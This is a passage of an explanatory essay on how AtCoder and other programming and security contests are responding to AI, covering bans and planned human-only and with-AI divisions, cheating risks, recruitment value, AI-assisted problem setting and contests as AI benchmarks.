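| Short Heuristic Contests | Banned since 29 August 2026, except for approved code completion and some translation |
| Long Heuristic Contests, planned "human only" division | Banned, with similar exceptions |
| Long Heuristic Contests, planned "with AI" division | Allowed, except for systems built to solve these contests |
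| Onsite contests, including the AWTF | Under consideration: banned, or allowed under much stricter limits than online |

AtCoder tolerates code completion in Heuristic Contests because the programs are much longer and completion tools respond immediately, without spending time working on the problem.

According to AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), people in both divisions would solve the same problem and appear in the same table, with a mark beside each name. Each division would have its own ratings. Even the "with AI" division would exclude Sakana AI's ALE-Agent, because AtCoder wants people to compete at solving problems, not at building AI systems.

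The survey closed on 17 August. AtCoder does not seem to have published the answers, but by the time it announced the final rules for short contests, it had moved from considering the two divisions to planning them. It has not given a starting date.

The split gives people who like working with AI an honest way to take part, but it does not make cheating in the human-only division easier to detect. KalmarCTF, a computer-security contest, let teams declare that they made little use of AI and listed them on a separate scoreboard without prizes, so they had little reason to lie. A human-only rating on AtCoder would be worth more than a place on that scoreboard, so people would have more reason to cheat.

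AtCoder expects that few people will write much code without AI, so it does not want to tighten the rules every time the models improve. Once the technology is cheap enough, AtCoder may offer everyone an official AI with the same credit limit and ban all others. Contestants would then compete partly on how well they use it. This would remove the advantage of an expensive plan, but contestants at home could still secretly use a second model.

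### How far the chess comparison goes

*The importance of competitive programming* (2026) compares contestants with chess players who strive to become grandmasters although programs such as Stockfish are stronger. It adds that human creativity finds ideas the best chess programs cannot. That claim is a weak basis for defending contests, since the OpenAI system solved two problems that none of the twelve finalists solved. But the chess comparison holds without it, because finalists can still want to beat each other whatever a machine scores. Andrew He, for example, gave "Win it all!" as his aim for the 2026 final.

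People have kept holding programming contests. On 27 November and 4 December 2026, traP, a student club at the Institute of Science Tokyo, ran one with problems written by its members. n3 (2026), who tested all the problems, apologized in *【writeup】作問ハッカソン 2026 を開催しました！！* for finishing the write-up late because of an AtCoder Beginner Contest.

The students used AI throughout the preparation. n3 developed one problem by repeatedly giving ideas to an AI to solve. Another problem was a variant of Nim, a game in which players take turns removing stones from piles. An AI identified it as an unsolved research problem, and OpenAI's Codex then solved it with the proof checker Lean. The club reworked the solution so that people could understand it and used the problem in the contest. AI was worse at judging difficulty, and suggested placing one of the harder problems third.

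Neither AtCoder nor Codeforces seems to have published figures showing whether participation has changed since July. Before then, a commenter on DNR's blog had noticed that only 17,000 people entered a round and hoped that those who truly loved the sport would remain. AtCoder plans to decide how often to hold short and long Heuristic Contests based on how many people take part.

Chess also faces the problem of online qualification, though on a smaller scale. *Road to Weissenhaus 2027* (2026), from the international chess federation FIDE, assigns the last three places in each of the two fields at the 2027 Freestyle Chess World Championship through online events. AtCoder fills all twelve places in its Algorithm final that way. A chess website also has more evidence, because it can compare every move of a game with a chess program's choices, while a contest judge may receive only one finished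 program per problem.

AtCoder could make qualification safer by adding an onsite round, but it would then have to supervise far more than 24 people in person. *Rumination on AI and competitive programming*, an essay by a competitor, predicts that the IOI and the ICPC will survive because their finals are onsite, but is much more pessimistic about online contests.

### Contests as a way to a job

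The comparison with chess doesn't hold for jobs, because few people learn chess to get hired, while a good AtCoder rating has had value in the job market. Takahashi wrote that users in the top 30% on AtCoder matched the top 1–2% in the algorithm tests of other recruitment sites, and that more than 20 companies had held contests on AtCoder.

Companies were still interested in programming contests in 2026. In one beginner contest that year, AtCoder (2026) linked to its job site and included a survey for a ranking of popular employers.

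AI makes a contest rating less useful to employers. They can no longer be sure that an applicant earned it, and they may have less need for someone who designs algorithms quickly when a model does it faster. A supervised test can solve only the first problem, though a rating earned honestly may still be a sign of persistence and general ability.

Some contests run by technology companies disappeared before AI could beat the best humans. *Rumination on AI and competitive programming* already listed Google's Code Jam and Topcoder among the losses. Meta's Hacker Cup, which began in 2011 as a way to find engineers, last ran in 2025. AI did not start the decline of contests as a recruiting tool, though it may have hastened it.

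### What contestants still learn

In *アルゴリズムの頂を創る* (高橋, 2021), Takahashi wrote that programming contests are a competition, not an educational service, and teach nothing about networks, databases or security. Their advantage was that people enjoyed them enough to keep practising, though he never claimed that they were the most efficient way to learn programming.

Someone who works out the painting machines formula still learns as much from it as they would have before the match in Tokyo, but scores have become a less reliable sign of learning. Some evidence comes from computer-security contests. In *Skill or Shortcut*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of data from a Carnegie Mellon training platform and found that, from 2023, scores bunched together and participants solved tasks much faster than earlier patterns would suggest. They see a growing gap between performance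 and expertise.

Contestants who follow the rules can still use a contest to find out what they can do alone. *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs* (2025) describes this as the main attraction for its author, a competitor. A ban on AI helps these contestants even if others break it, because it gives them a reason to switch the AI off for two hours. If others cheat, their ranking may be lower than it should be, but they will still know how many problems they solved.

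Contestants' programs now also help to train AI. AtCoder (2026) was due to start licensing users' code, including old submissions, to AI companies in August 2026, unless the users opted out. It said it needed the programme to keep contests free, which would mean that AI developers are helping to pay for contests where AI is banned.

### Contests as a test of AI

The Tokyo result most weakened the newest of the four purposes, testing AI systems. New problems still rule out memorized solutions, which is why Ginsburg's group ran NVIDIA's system during the IOI itself. But the OpenAI system got full marks in the Algorithm final, so a better system could only be faster or cheaper. In the Heuristic Division, a better system could still score higher, because a program's answers can nearly always be improved.

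Harder problems would make the Algorithm Division a useful test of AI again, but a worse contest for the people in it. If the five problems were hard enough to occupy an AI for seven hours, most of the twelve human finalists might score zero, and AtCoder would have no good way to choose a champion.

AtCoder sees a similar conflict in its short Heuristic Contests, where problems designed for people using AI could be too much for those without it. The organizers of ISUCON, the web-service contest, accepted that drawback. Its problem writers, including whywaita, put far more into the 2026 problem than in earlier years, trusting that contestants with AI would cope. AtCoder could instead set separate problems for people and machines, but then it could no longer compare their scores directly.

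In April 2026, before the match, AtCoder (2026) announced AHC064 as a qualifying contest for the 2027 World Tour Finals. It does not seem to have said whether an AI will compete there again.
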